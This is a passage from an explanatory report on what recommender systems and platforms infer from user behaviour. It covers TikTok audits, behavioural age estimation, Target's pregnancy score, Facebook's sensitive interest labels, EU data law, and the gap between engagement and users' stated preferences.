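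Boeker and Urman, whose accounts ran that same summer, found that following a creator changed the feed most, so they could not confirm that watch time mattered most. Watching longer had only a marginally larger effect than liking. The paper's abstract ranks liking ahead of watching, which suggests the gap was small.

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, reached a similar ranking from the donated histories of 220 real users. They counted a video as personalised if it had certain links to the user's past, such as a hashtag shared with a recent video the user had liked or watched to the end. On average, just over half of each user's first 1,000 videos qualified, compared with about 20 per cent when the researchers shuffled the videos between users. They concluded that TikTok was using known interests for 30 to 50 per cent of its recommendations.

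The quarter of users with the most personalised feeds liked 14 per cent of their videos, while the quarter with the least personalised feeds liked 3 per cent. The two groups differed much less in how much of each video they watched, averaging 93 and 84 per cent. Vombatkere and colleagues therefore ranked following and liking above watching as influences on the feed. But their definition of a personalised video included likes and follows. Someone who liked many videos would have had more matches by chance, and so a higher personalisation score, even if TikTok had ignored the likes.

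In early 2025 Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, reran the earlier experiments with new accounts and found a different order. Watching was now the strongest signal and following came second. Liking helped only when the account liked videos on set topics and not at random. The ranking depended heavily on how they measured personalisation:

| Measure | Result |
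|---|---|
| Drop in the popularity of the videos shown, as a sign of niche tastes | Liking and following at random had the largest effect (a 67% drop, against 18% for control accounts); watching random videos longer seemed to work in reverse (2% against 38%) |
| Falling similarity between the hashtags in the active and control feeds | Watching had the most effect, but similarity fell by only one or two percentage points |
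| Share of videos with a hashtag from the account's list of interests | Watching was ahead at first; liking overtook it after about 1,000 videos |

The recommender may not have received the test accounts' likes and follows. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' data under European privacy law, the watch histories were almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app did appear. The experiment is good evidence that watching videos affects recommendations, but it can't establish that watching affects them more than likes and follows do for people who use the app.

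Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, needed accounts that TikTok would treat as left-leaning or right-leaning. In a pilot, accounts that passively watched many partisan videos did not end up with a meaningfully partisan feed. The researchers then had each account search for five partisan channels a day and watch ten videos from each. After three to five days, 17 of the 20 accounts passed the researchers' test. Among those 17, left-leaning videos made up an average of 45 per cent of the feed for left-leaning accounts, and right-leaning videos made up an average of 41 per cent for right-leaning ones.

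Yan and Wu think a search is a clearer sign of intent than watch time. The pilot's script may also have been part of the problem, because the record of an account that watches everything it is given shows no contrast between what it watches and what it skips. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts watched one topic and skipped the rest, so their records did show this contrast.

### The same script on different topics

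TikTok can respond very differently to the same behaviour depending on the topic. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days. They used a language model to classify each video as relevant to the account's interests or not, based on its description and audio transcript. The account watched each relevant video in full, liked it and bookmarked it, so the audit does not isolate the effect of watch time.

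Thirty-two accounts began by watching 25 videos on cooking and 25 on a divisive topic. Videos on their interests soon made up about 70 per cent of the feed, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Another 32 accounts began with only the divisive topic, though they still watched cooking videos when any came up. Eight accounts were assigned to each topic, and over 15 days each group of eight came across these totals:

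| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

Popularity can't fully explain the gap, because the leading hashtags on vaccines were about as widely used as those on US politics. Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok holds back topics that attract misinformation. If so, the recommender may have detected the interest in climate change, but other rules may have kept that interest from affecting the feed. A feed shows what a service does with its estimate of a user's interests, so the estimate could be better than the feed suggests.

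A feed can also lean one way for reasons unrelated to the account. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes an experiment with 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks before the 2024 American election. Accounts that had first watched Republican videos received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than accounts that had first watched Democratic ones. The difference was larger than the videos' likes, comments and shares would predict. However, the Republican channels used for training more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders, so the two groups' viewing histories differed in more than party.

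In January 2026, four of Pecher and colleagues' test accounts showed equal interest in both sides of US politics, but TikTok sent them mostly left-leaning videos. The studies' designs differ too much to show that TikTok changed between them, and Pecher and colleagues point out that the news at the time may explain their result.

An inferred interest can also affect the ads a user sees. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik et al., 2026) paired TikTok accounts registered as minors with adult accounts that had the same interests. European law bans showing minors ads based on profiling, and the ads that companies bought through TikTok's own system showed no sign of matching the minors' interests. Promotional videos by brands and influencers did match them, five to eight times as strongly as the formal ads shown to adults matched the adults' interests. The law's definition of an advertisement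 does not cover these videos, because nobody pays TikTok to show them. The audit used only three pairs of accounts over ten days.

### What a scripted viewer leaves out

A test account has one or two planted interests and always follows its rule, whereas real users sometimes get bored with a topic, watch something out of curiosity or leave a video running unattended. Kaplan and colleagues' 44.5 per cent therefore measures how quickly TikTok can infer a simple rule from behaviour, and they do not claim that real users would get equally personalised feeds.

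A test account also has no person behind it, so it can't show whether TikTok judges a user's age, politics or mood correctly. *AutoLike* (2025) shows that a feed's response depends little on whether there is such a person. In eight experiments, its program learned by trial and error which actions would push TikTok's feed towards a topic the researchers had picked, although the program had no preference for any of the videos.

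These experiments also cannot show that a recommender represents its users at all. A service with only a table of related videos, like the lists Calandrino and colleagues studied, would still show more cooking videos to someone who had watched some, and it would treat an account with a copied history the same as the original.

All the test accounts were also new. The longest-running in these TikTok audits lasted 16 days, while the histories Masood and colleagues collected from real users covered at least 170 days.

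## What companies infer from behaviour in practice

Several companies now estimate users' ages from their behaviour and change the service accordingly, so the estimates are probably useful. Their accuracy is harder to judge, because companies publish few figures and the most famous stories spread because they were striking, so they may not be typical.

### Estimating age from what people watch

In August 2025 YouTube began using machine learning to estimate whether its American users were under 18. YouTube says the signals include the types of videos a person searches for, the categories they have watched and the age of the account. The estimate overrides the birthday the user entered. When the model classes someone as a teenager, YouTube turns off personalised advertising, blocks age-restricted videos and limits repeated recommendations of some kinds of content. An adult classed as a teenager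 by mistake can appeal with a credit card or a government ID. According to a YouTube help page, the model also runs in Australia, Brazil, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area.

Meta (2022) explained that its "adult classifier" used profile information, the date the account was created, and interactions with other profiles and content. The classifier could work because people of similar ages tend to interact with similar things, the kind of regularity that put Ana next to Ben in the toy recommender. Meta also checked how well it worked for new users, who had not yet interacted with much.

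Meta built the classifier because it didn't trust the birthdays people entered, so it needed another way to establish their real ages when testing it. Its staff read posts with the identifying details removed, such as posts about birthdays, and judged whether an adult or a teenager had written each one. Any accuracy figure from this test depends on those judgements and on who writes such posts, and a 14-year-old posing as an adult has a reason not to write them.

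Meta has since added other evidence. *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) lists what people like, comment on or linger over, who their friends are and when they log in. Someone who is always offline during school hours is probably at school. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) adds to these mentions of school grades and visual clues in photos, which the company uses to find children under 13. Meta also reports moving millions of Instagram accounts it suspected of belonging to teenagers, including some with adult birthdays, into teen accounts. That figure covers four countries and doesn't show how many of the account holders were teenagers. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) points out that Meta published no accuracy figures with the announcement.

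TikTok told Reuters in January 2026 that it was introducing a similar system across Europe to find children under 13. The system flags accounts based on profile information, posted videos and behaviour, and moderators review the flagged accounts before TikTok removes any.

Age estimation has also spread beyond services that recommend videos and posts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Its signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time and the person's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics that people talk about. Since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users it estimates to be under 18 in a separate version of the chatbot, which OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026)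 describes. The estimate can change, so an adult may be moved to the teenage version after months of using the ordinary one.

### Which mistakes the companies count

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's age-detection system at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate some 12 million would be classed as adults. There is no matching figure for adults classed as minors. OpenAI applies the teenage safeguards when it is unsure of a user's age, which reduces the number of minors treated as adults but increases the number of adults treated as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were getting stuck in teen mode.

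Meta now has to meet numerical limits. A federal judge entered a consent judgment on 26 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release*. It settles claims by 52 attorneys general of American states and territories that Meta's design of Instagram and Facebook harmed young people. Meta must apply at least one method of age assessment to every user in those places. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the settlement, reproduces the largest shares of minors that a method may take for adults:

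| Method | Time allowed | Ages 13 to 15 | Ages 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed from another company | 1 year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | 1 year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | 2 years | 5% | 10% |

The limits exclude minors who trick the method, even though they are the users who most want to pass as adults. EFF also objects that the settlement sets no limit on the share of adults misclassified as minors. Without one, a model can meet any of the limits in the table by classifying more people as minors.

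Suppose a service has 1,000 users, 100 aged 13 to 15 and 900 adults, and the model's scores for the two groups follow bell curves with the same spread. Each model below misclassifies exactly 5 per cent of the minors as adults, as Meta's own methods may after two years.

| AUC of the model | Minors it flags | Adults it flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 95 | 444 | 18% |
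| 0.95 | 95 | 223 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 95 | 45 | 68% |

All three models comply, but the first treats about half of the adults as teenagers, so compliance alone doesn't show that Meta's model is any good. Meta does have a commercial reason to avoid that mistake, since the settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day by default, not counting long videos.

Even a full count of successful appeals wouldn't fill the gap either. An adult in teen mode may appeal, but a 15-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult has no reason to. Some adults will also accept the restrictions to avoid sending in a selfie or an ID. The settlement's annual tests and outside audits should produce better figures, but the first deadline for meeting the limits is in 2027. Other companies may follow Meta, because about 30 per cent of the settlement money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching measures, according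 to the privacy group EPIC.

### Target's pregnancy score

Most of what the public knows about the best-known case of inference from purchases comes from Charles Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), in the *New York Times Magazine*. Duhigg interviewed Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retail chain Target. The company's marketers wanted to reach pregnant women before they gave birth, because new parents change their shopping habits and every competitor sends them offers once the birth appears in public records.

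Target linked each customer's purchases to an identification number, and some customers had joined its baby registry and given their due date. Pole looked at how these women's purchases changed as the date approached. Many bought supplements such as calcium and zinc in the first 20 weeks, and larger quantities of unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. He used purchases of about 25 products to calculate a pregnancy score and estimate a due date. He applied this method to all of Target's regular female customers and got a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

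The registry supplied the known answers, as questionnaires did in the academic studies, so the model learned only from women who had told a shop they were pregnant. Duhigg gives no error rate. The 87 per cent figure sometimes quoted from his article is the chance of pregnancy assigned to a made-up shopper in a Target employee's example. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate but declined to go through them.

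In the article's famous anecdote, a man walked into a Target near Minneapolis and complained that the company had sent his daughter, who was still at school, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father said he had since learned she was pregnant. Duhigg attributes the story to an employee who took part in the conversation, but he does not name the employee or the family. The article also does not show that Target sent the girl the coupons because of her pregnancy score.

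Tim Harford (2014), in the *Financial Times* article *Big data: are we making a big mistake?*, gave a more general reason for doubt, which is that nobody hears about the women who got baby coupons but weren't pregnant. The statistician Kaiser Fung told him that there were probably a great many of them. Duhigg reported that Target learned to mix its baby offers with unrelated ones, such as lawn mowers, so that women wouldn't realise what the company had guessed. The mixed mailings would also make sense if, as Harford suggested, Target knew that many of the recipients weren't pregnant.

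The anecdote may well be true, but a method with almost any error rate could produce one correct guess. Pole's account of the method is much better evidence. A large retailer thought purchases revealed enough about pregnancy to base its mailings on them, and for coupons even a rather inaccurate score can pay for itself.

### Facebook's sensitive labels

Target kept its scores private, but Facebook let advertisers choose audiences by the interests it had assigned to people, so outsiders could count how many users had each interest. In *Unveiling and Quantifying Facebook Exploitation of Sensitive Personal Data for Advertising Purposes*, González Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018) began with about 126,000 different interests that Facebook had assigned to more than 4,500 people who had installed the team's browser extension. They used software to pick out interests that might be sensitive, and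 a panel of 12 reviewers narrowed these down to 2,092, including "homosexuality", "Islam" and "reproductive health". The researchers then used Facebook's advertising tool to look up how many users in each country had such labels.

Researchers estimated that Facebook had assigned at least one sensitive interest to 73 per cent of its users in the European Union, or about 40 per cent of the EU's population. The estimate depends on which interests count as sensitive, and the list included broad subjects such as Christianity and veganism. It is also weak evidence of what the labelled people were like, because someone can read about Islam without being a Muslim. Facebook maintained that an interest was not a personal characteristic.

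Hitlin and Rainie (2019) came closer to measuring accuracy in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, a Pew Research Center survey. They had 963 American users open the page that listed their labels and say whether the labels were right. Facebook had assigned about half of them a political leaning, and 73 per cent of those said the label described them very or somewhat accurately. It had given 21 per cent a "multicultural affinity", such as African American or Hispanic. Of these, 60 per cent said they felt a strong affinity with the group, and 57 per cent said they belonged to it. These figures probably overstate the labels' accuracy a little, since people often agree with a description put in front of them. They also cover only the users to whom Facebook had assigned these labels.

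In November 2021 Meta announced that it would remove thousands of ad targeting options referring to causes, organisations and public figures connected with health, ethnicity, politics, religion or sexual orientation. The political options it removed in 2022 were among them. The removals changed what advertisers could select, but Meta's software still decided which members of the chosen audience saw each ad.

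An earlier experiment shows how much that second step can matter. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook job ads with identical targeting settings. Facebook showed the ads for supermarket cashiers to an audience that was 85 per cent female, and those for lumber jobs to one that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The software had evidently predicted who would respond to each ad, and its predictions differed by sex and race.

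### Netflix's artwork

A similar dispute arose in 2018 over the pictures Netflix uses to advertise its titles. Netflix has several images for each title and chooses which one to show each viewer. Its engineers explained the method in *Artwork Personalization at Netflix* (2017). The system shows some images at random and records whether people play the title. It then learns which image is most likely to get a viewer with a given history to play it. In the engineers' example, someone who watches a lot of romances might see *Good Will Hunting* advertised with a picture of Matt Damon and Minnie Driver, while someone who prefers comedies might see Robin Williams.

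In October 2018 the writer Stacia L. Brown, who is black, posted the picture Netflix had shown her for *Like Father*, a comedy starring Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer. The picture showed two black actors with small parts. Other black subscribers reported similar images, such as one of Chiwetel Ejiofor for *Love Actually*. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity, so it can't use them to personalise anything. It said it used only viewing history.

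Brown and Netflix may both have been right. If people who have watched many films with black leads are more likely to press play when the picture shows a black actor, the system will learn to show them such pictures, and many of those viewers will be black. The system can do this without a label for race. As with embeddings, it could be responding to a taste that is more common in one group without representing the group, though the difference may not matter much to a viewer who feels misled by the picture.

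The screenshots can't establish how often this happened. Netflix showed different people different actors in its artwork for *Love Actually*, and viewers were more likely to post the images that looked suspicious. A proper test would have compared the artwork shown to accounts set up with different viewing histories, as the TikTok audits did with feeds. Netflix's reply establishes only that it didn't record race, and a company that doesn't record race can still treat people differently in ways that closely follow it.

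### How European law treats a guess

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals someone's ethnicity, politics or religion, or that concerns their health or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A viewing history doesn't directly record any of these things, so the ban covers it only if "reveals" includes what others can infer from it.

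The EU Court of Justice ruled in August 2022, in case C-184/20, that publishing data from which people can deduce a sensitive trait counts as processing sensitive data. Lithuania had required the head of a publicly funded organisation to file a declaration of interests, part of which would appear online. The declaration named the person's spouse or partner, and a partner's name usually reveals the declarant's sexual orientation.

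Two later rulings concern data that is closer to selection records. In case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, the court considered Meta's collection of data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. It held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In October 2024, in case C-21/23, it held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even when the customer might be buying them for someone else.

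The rulings don't settle how strong an inference has to be for the data behind it to count as sensitive. A partner's name or an order for medicine supports one fairly obvious conclusion. Kosinski and colleagues predicted sexual orientation from Likes for pop singers and television series, each of which revealed very little on its own. If such weak evidence counts once a model combines it, almost every long record of a person's choices is sensitive data, but if it doesn't, the ban doesn't cover much of what a recommender learns about its users.

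The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, adds narrower rules. Platforms may not show ads based on profiling with sensitive data, or show any ads based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. The rule on sensitive data covers only ads, so anyone challenging a feed that picks videos by inferred religion would have to use the GDPR.

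Campaigners have had some success with these rules. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, after civil society groups complained that membership could reveal sensitive traits. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps automatically switched back to the profiled feed. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep the user's choice in place.

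Age is not one of the GDPR's sensitive categories, and the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. The American settlement, however, requires Meta to assess its users' ages. Meta must also keep monitoring accounts it has already accepted as adult, and ask for another age check if a user's behaviour suggests they are a teenager. Users who refuse the check can stay, but Meta must treat them as teenagers.

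## Where behaviour and people's own judgements part

Recommenders also rely on the assumption that people want more of whatever they watch. This is harder to check than whether a user is 15, which has a right answer. Economists call the wants they infer from someone's choices *revealed preferences*, and the wants a person reports *stated preferences*. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest may empty the bowl while wishing the host would take it away, but a host who looks only at the bowl will refill it.

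### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Their model splits the user into two decision-makers. The reflective self has a considered view of how much to watch, and the model takes its view as what the user really wants. The impulsive self only reacts to the last video. A session works like this:

- Each video is worth v on average to the reflective self while it is interested, and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
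- After each video, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further videos are worth nothing to it but still cost W.
- After each video, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, and the user then watches the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave.

On average, this gives

videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

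value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the time when the user is interested, and the second covers the time they keep watching after losing interest. A user who expects a negative value doesn't use the platform. The platform can measure how many videos the user watches but not what the videos are worth to them.

Suppose v is 6 and W is 1, and a user starts with q = 0.5 and p = 0. This user watches two videos per session and gets a value of 10. The platform then changes which videos it shows, and sessions get longer. The new videos may stay interesting for longer, which raises q, or be harder to stop watching, which raises p.

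| Average videos per session | Value to the user if q rose | Value to the user if p rose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 11 | 55 | 1 |
| 12 | 60 | 0 |

If p rises any further, the user in the last column quits. Until then, the platform sees the same rising average in both cases.

An analyst could still tell these two cases apart by the spread of session lengths, which differs even though the averages match, but this doesn't always work. A user with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 watches 11 videos on average, and so does a user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Session length depends on the sum of two random waiting times, one set by q and the other by p, so swapping the two values leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. No number of recorded sessions could separate these users, even though the first gets a value of 49 per session and the second gets 1.

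Asking the two users how much they valued their sessions would quickly tell them apart. In this model, a session that runs to 20 videos is worth 92.5 on average to the first user and −6.5 to the second. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest looking at how often people come back, and inserting breaks to see who leaves when the impulsive self is interrupted. The proof applies only to a log of session lengths, and real platforms also have some of this other information.

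Behaviour can mislead even if the user has no impulsive self. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need five long-winded tutorials where two good ones would do. With p = 0, lowering v from 6 to 2 and raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the session from two videos to five but cuts its value from 10 to 5.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising consumption is nearly ideal for users if nothing on offer is very hard to stop watching and everything is about equally valuable. The model also shows that people's behaviour can differ from their own judgements, but finding out how often this happens requires data.

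### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared behaviour with people's own judgements on Twitter, now X. Twitter ranked posts by predicted *engagement*, a mix of explicit and implicit feedback that includes likes, replies and time spent on a post. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers shuffled the two sets together and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

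Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random ranked tweet would get a higher rating than a random recent one about 52 per cent of the time overall, but only 45 per cent if both were political. This conversion is rough because users could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

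In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Engagement was therefore generally a weak guide to what users said they wanted, and for political tweets it ran opposite to their stated preferences. The political tweets selected by the ranking also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore give them a more one-sided feed. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. With a larger pool, users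 might have found civil tweets from the other side that they liked.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) is a smaller study of quality rather than politics. Young American adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them more.

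That result covers only 20 people, whom the researchers selected because they showed a gap, so it can't show how common the gap is. Only four people were excluded for not showing one, but the test was easy to meet. Participants had to engage with unreliable news and then give that kind of post no more than one of their ten coins, when an even split across the eight posts would give each 1.25.

People may also give the answer they think they ought to. Someone who asks for fact-checks and reads gossip may have poor self-control, or may prefer gossip and not want to admit it. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the preferences people hold on reflection are their true ones.

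One way to test a stated preference is to act on it and see whether the person likes the result. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) did this with feeds based on interviews about what people wanted. Participants preferred the interview-based feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline feed 29 per cent, and had no preference 23 per cent of the time. A structured manual method of stating preferences did no better than the baseline, so how a service asks about preferences makes a difference.

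### What platforms found when they asked

Platforms have started to add survey questions to their feeds. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3 per cent, so viewers disagreed with more than half of the matches. A model trained on survey answers reached 63.2 per cent. When Meta used this model to adjust rankings in a test with more than ten million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent.

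The new model's inputs include the behaviour predictions that Meta's main system was already making. The behavioural record therefore probably contained more information about people's judgements than the old rules had extracted, and the survey answers helped to extract more of it.

These answers are rare. The Chinese video service Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" after about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of viewers respond (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). The company therefore gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watched 332 videos a day, the average among the TikTok donors, would answer about once a month.

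Kuaishou's engineers gave the survey answers their own small set of adjustable numbers in the ranking model, so that the far more plentiful clicks and watch times wouldn't outweigh them. In a week-long test, satisfied answers rose by 0.5 to 0.9 per cent and watch time by about 0.5 per cent.

In both companies' tests, satisfaction and engagement rose together, so the two don't always conflict. But these are reports of successful projects, and a change that made people happier but led them to leave sooner would have been less likely to be adopted or published.

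The questions a company asks also depend on what it wants to improve. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. The questions were whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the third question raised the accuracy of predicting who would come back the next day from 78 to 83 per cent, while answers to the first left it at 78 per cent.

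The question closest to a considered judgement was therefore the least useful to a company trying to bring people back. When predicted answers to the question about returning were used in ranking for two weeks, visits per user rose by only 0.03 per cent, while presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent.

Individual engagement signals, such as likes and watch time, carried little information about how people would answer the question about returning. But Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model on many of these signals together, along with facts about the video, and its most confident predictions of a positive answer were right 80 per cent of the time. The whole record may therefore reveal a judgement even when no single signal does.

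Surveys also miss some people. Kuaishou shows its question only after seven seconds or half the video, so viewers who skip at once can't say why. Bakhshi and colleagues included skipped videos and gave more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. This corrects for differences the company can measure, such as age and activity, but not for a dislike of the platform that also makes people ignore its surveys.

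### Predicting the next skip

Predicting behaviour is itself difficult, at least for outsiders. In *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used TikTok histories donated by 100 people, with 2.65 million videos they could analyse. They used a model that processes pictures and sound to describe each video, and reduced each description to 100 numbers. They then trained a random forest to predict whether a donor would watch more than 10 per cent of a video, which happened about half the time.

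| What the model received | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Video content, time, and the user's identity and current session | 69.6% | 0.795 |
| The same without video content | 66.5% | 0.757 |
| The same without the user's identity and current session | 69.7% | 0.771 |

Removing all information about who was watching did not reduce accuracy, though it lowered the AUC a little. This may be because TikTok had already chosen the videos to suit each person, so the content indicated something about the viewer.

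The 70 per cent comes from the researchers' model, not TikTok's. It shows that an outsider can predict skips moderately well. TikTok may be able to predict them better, because it can compare each user with a vast number of others and it records likes, pauses and repeat viewings that this model didn't use.

In another part of the study, 68 people watched their own TikTok feeds in a browser for two ten-minute sessions and rated them. Among the unaltered sessions that the researchers could compare with a person's donated history, those that differed more from past viewing got slightly higher quality ratings. A model that perfectly predicted more viewing of the same kind would miss this preference for novelty.

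### Exposure, position and length

Some of the gap between behaviour and preference arises because people can choose only from what a service shows them, which statisticians call *exposure bias*. Suppose half of all users like documentaries, and a service shows a new one to 90 per cent of them and to 10 per cent of everyone else. If 80 per cent of the documentary lovers who see it click on it, and 20 per cent of the others who see it do, the click rate in the service's log is 74 per cent. If everyone saw it, the rate would be 50 per cent.

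The standard correction, *inverse propensity weighting*, divides each observation by the probability that the service would show the item to that person. Each documentary lover then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 people, and each of the others as 1/0.1, or ten people, which brings the estimate back to 50 per cent. But a few people with large weights can change the estimate a lot. If the service never shows documentaries to the others, weighting cannot recover what they would have done. Services can fix this by showing some items at random, though the people who get them receive worse recommendations.

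The effects of exposure also build up over time. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the ranking has shown them. The ranking had therefore partly shaped the study's comparison feed, which consisted of recent tweets from followed accounts.

*Position bias* arises because people are more likely to notice, and so to click, items near the top of a list. If people look at the first post 90 per cent of the time and click on it 18 per cent of the time, but look at the tenth 30 per cent of the time and click on it 9 per cent of the time, the first seems twice as popular. Dividing clicks by looks gives 20 per cent for the first and 30 per cent for the tenth, so the tenth appealed more to those who saw it.

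A service can randomly swap posts and compare the clicks to estimate how often people look at each position. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) used a related design, changing the rank of posts in screenshots of Reddit's list of popular posts. Dividing clicks by how often people look at a position assumes that position affects only whether they look. If people also trust the top result more, the correction is too small.

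Order still seems to matter in a feed that plays one video at a time, where there is no list to scan. When Masood and colleagues secretly removed a random 30 per cent of the videos from a session, average engagement ratings fell from 5.26 to 4.79 out of 7, even though participants could scroll to as many new videos as they liked.

Watch time also favours longer videos, a problem known as *duration bias*. In *SILC*, their study of video delivery, Masood and colleagues found that the donors' median TikTok video lasted 23 seconds, with a quarter of the videos lasting 11 seconds or less and another quarter a minute or more. Watching an 11-second video to the end adds 11 seconds of watch time, but giving up halfway through a one-minute video adds 30, so a recommender that maximises watch time will favour the video the viewer abandoned.

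Using the share of the video watched removes this advantage but favours shorter videos. By the 10 per cent rule in the prediction study, a viewer who skips after two seconds has "watched" any video shorter than 20 seconds. The rule may have counted many quick rejections of short videos as signs of interest. A better correction compares each viewing with others of videos of about the same length. This can also remove real differences in quality if people chose the longer videos because they were better.

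These methods all estimate what people would click or watch under fairer conditions. They would not help with the two users whose sessions were the same length, because the log of their behaviour was already accurate.

### Exploiting people without knowing what they value

A system with a detailed record of what people do can work against their considered goals without knowing what they would endorse on reflection. In the example above, a platform that can only make its videos harder to stop watching will keep doing so, because each step lengthens sessions, until they reach 12 videos and the user gets no value from visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever p is the only thing the platform can change. It happens even though the platform in their model is meant to make people happy and treats long sessions as a sign that they are.

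There is some evidence of a similar effect outside the model. Twitter ranked tweets based on predicted engagement, yet the tweets it selected made users feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues measured this immediately after each tweet. They note that experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility.

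In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people who kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. They report that ranking can reduce polarisation without losing engagement. If so, two rankings with equal engagement can affect people's attitudes differently.

So the objection is largely right, and a system's ignorance of people's considered goals does little to protect them. The risk depends more on whether the system is rewarded for changing behaviour and gets enough attempts to learn how. A video feed gets hundreds of attempts per user per day, with feedback within seconds on whether each one worked. Without many attempts and quick feedback, a system would have to rely more on understanding the person, as when persuading someone to make a one-time decision.

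Companies' ignorance of people's judgements may not last. Meta and Kuaishou trained their existing systems for predicting behaviour to predict those judgements too, by adding a one-question survey that most viewers never answer.

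## Technical tools that learn from which outputs people pick

Several technical tools now learn from which molecules or pieces of code people choose, and they are the closest thing to a solver that learns from its adoption record. These choices depend partly on facts that have nothing to do with the person choosing, because a compound may be impossible to make and a line of code may not run. A video can't be checked for correctness in this way.

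### Chemists choosing between two molecules

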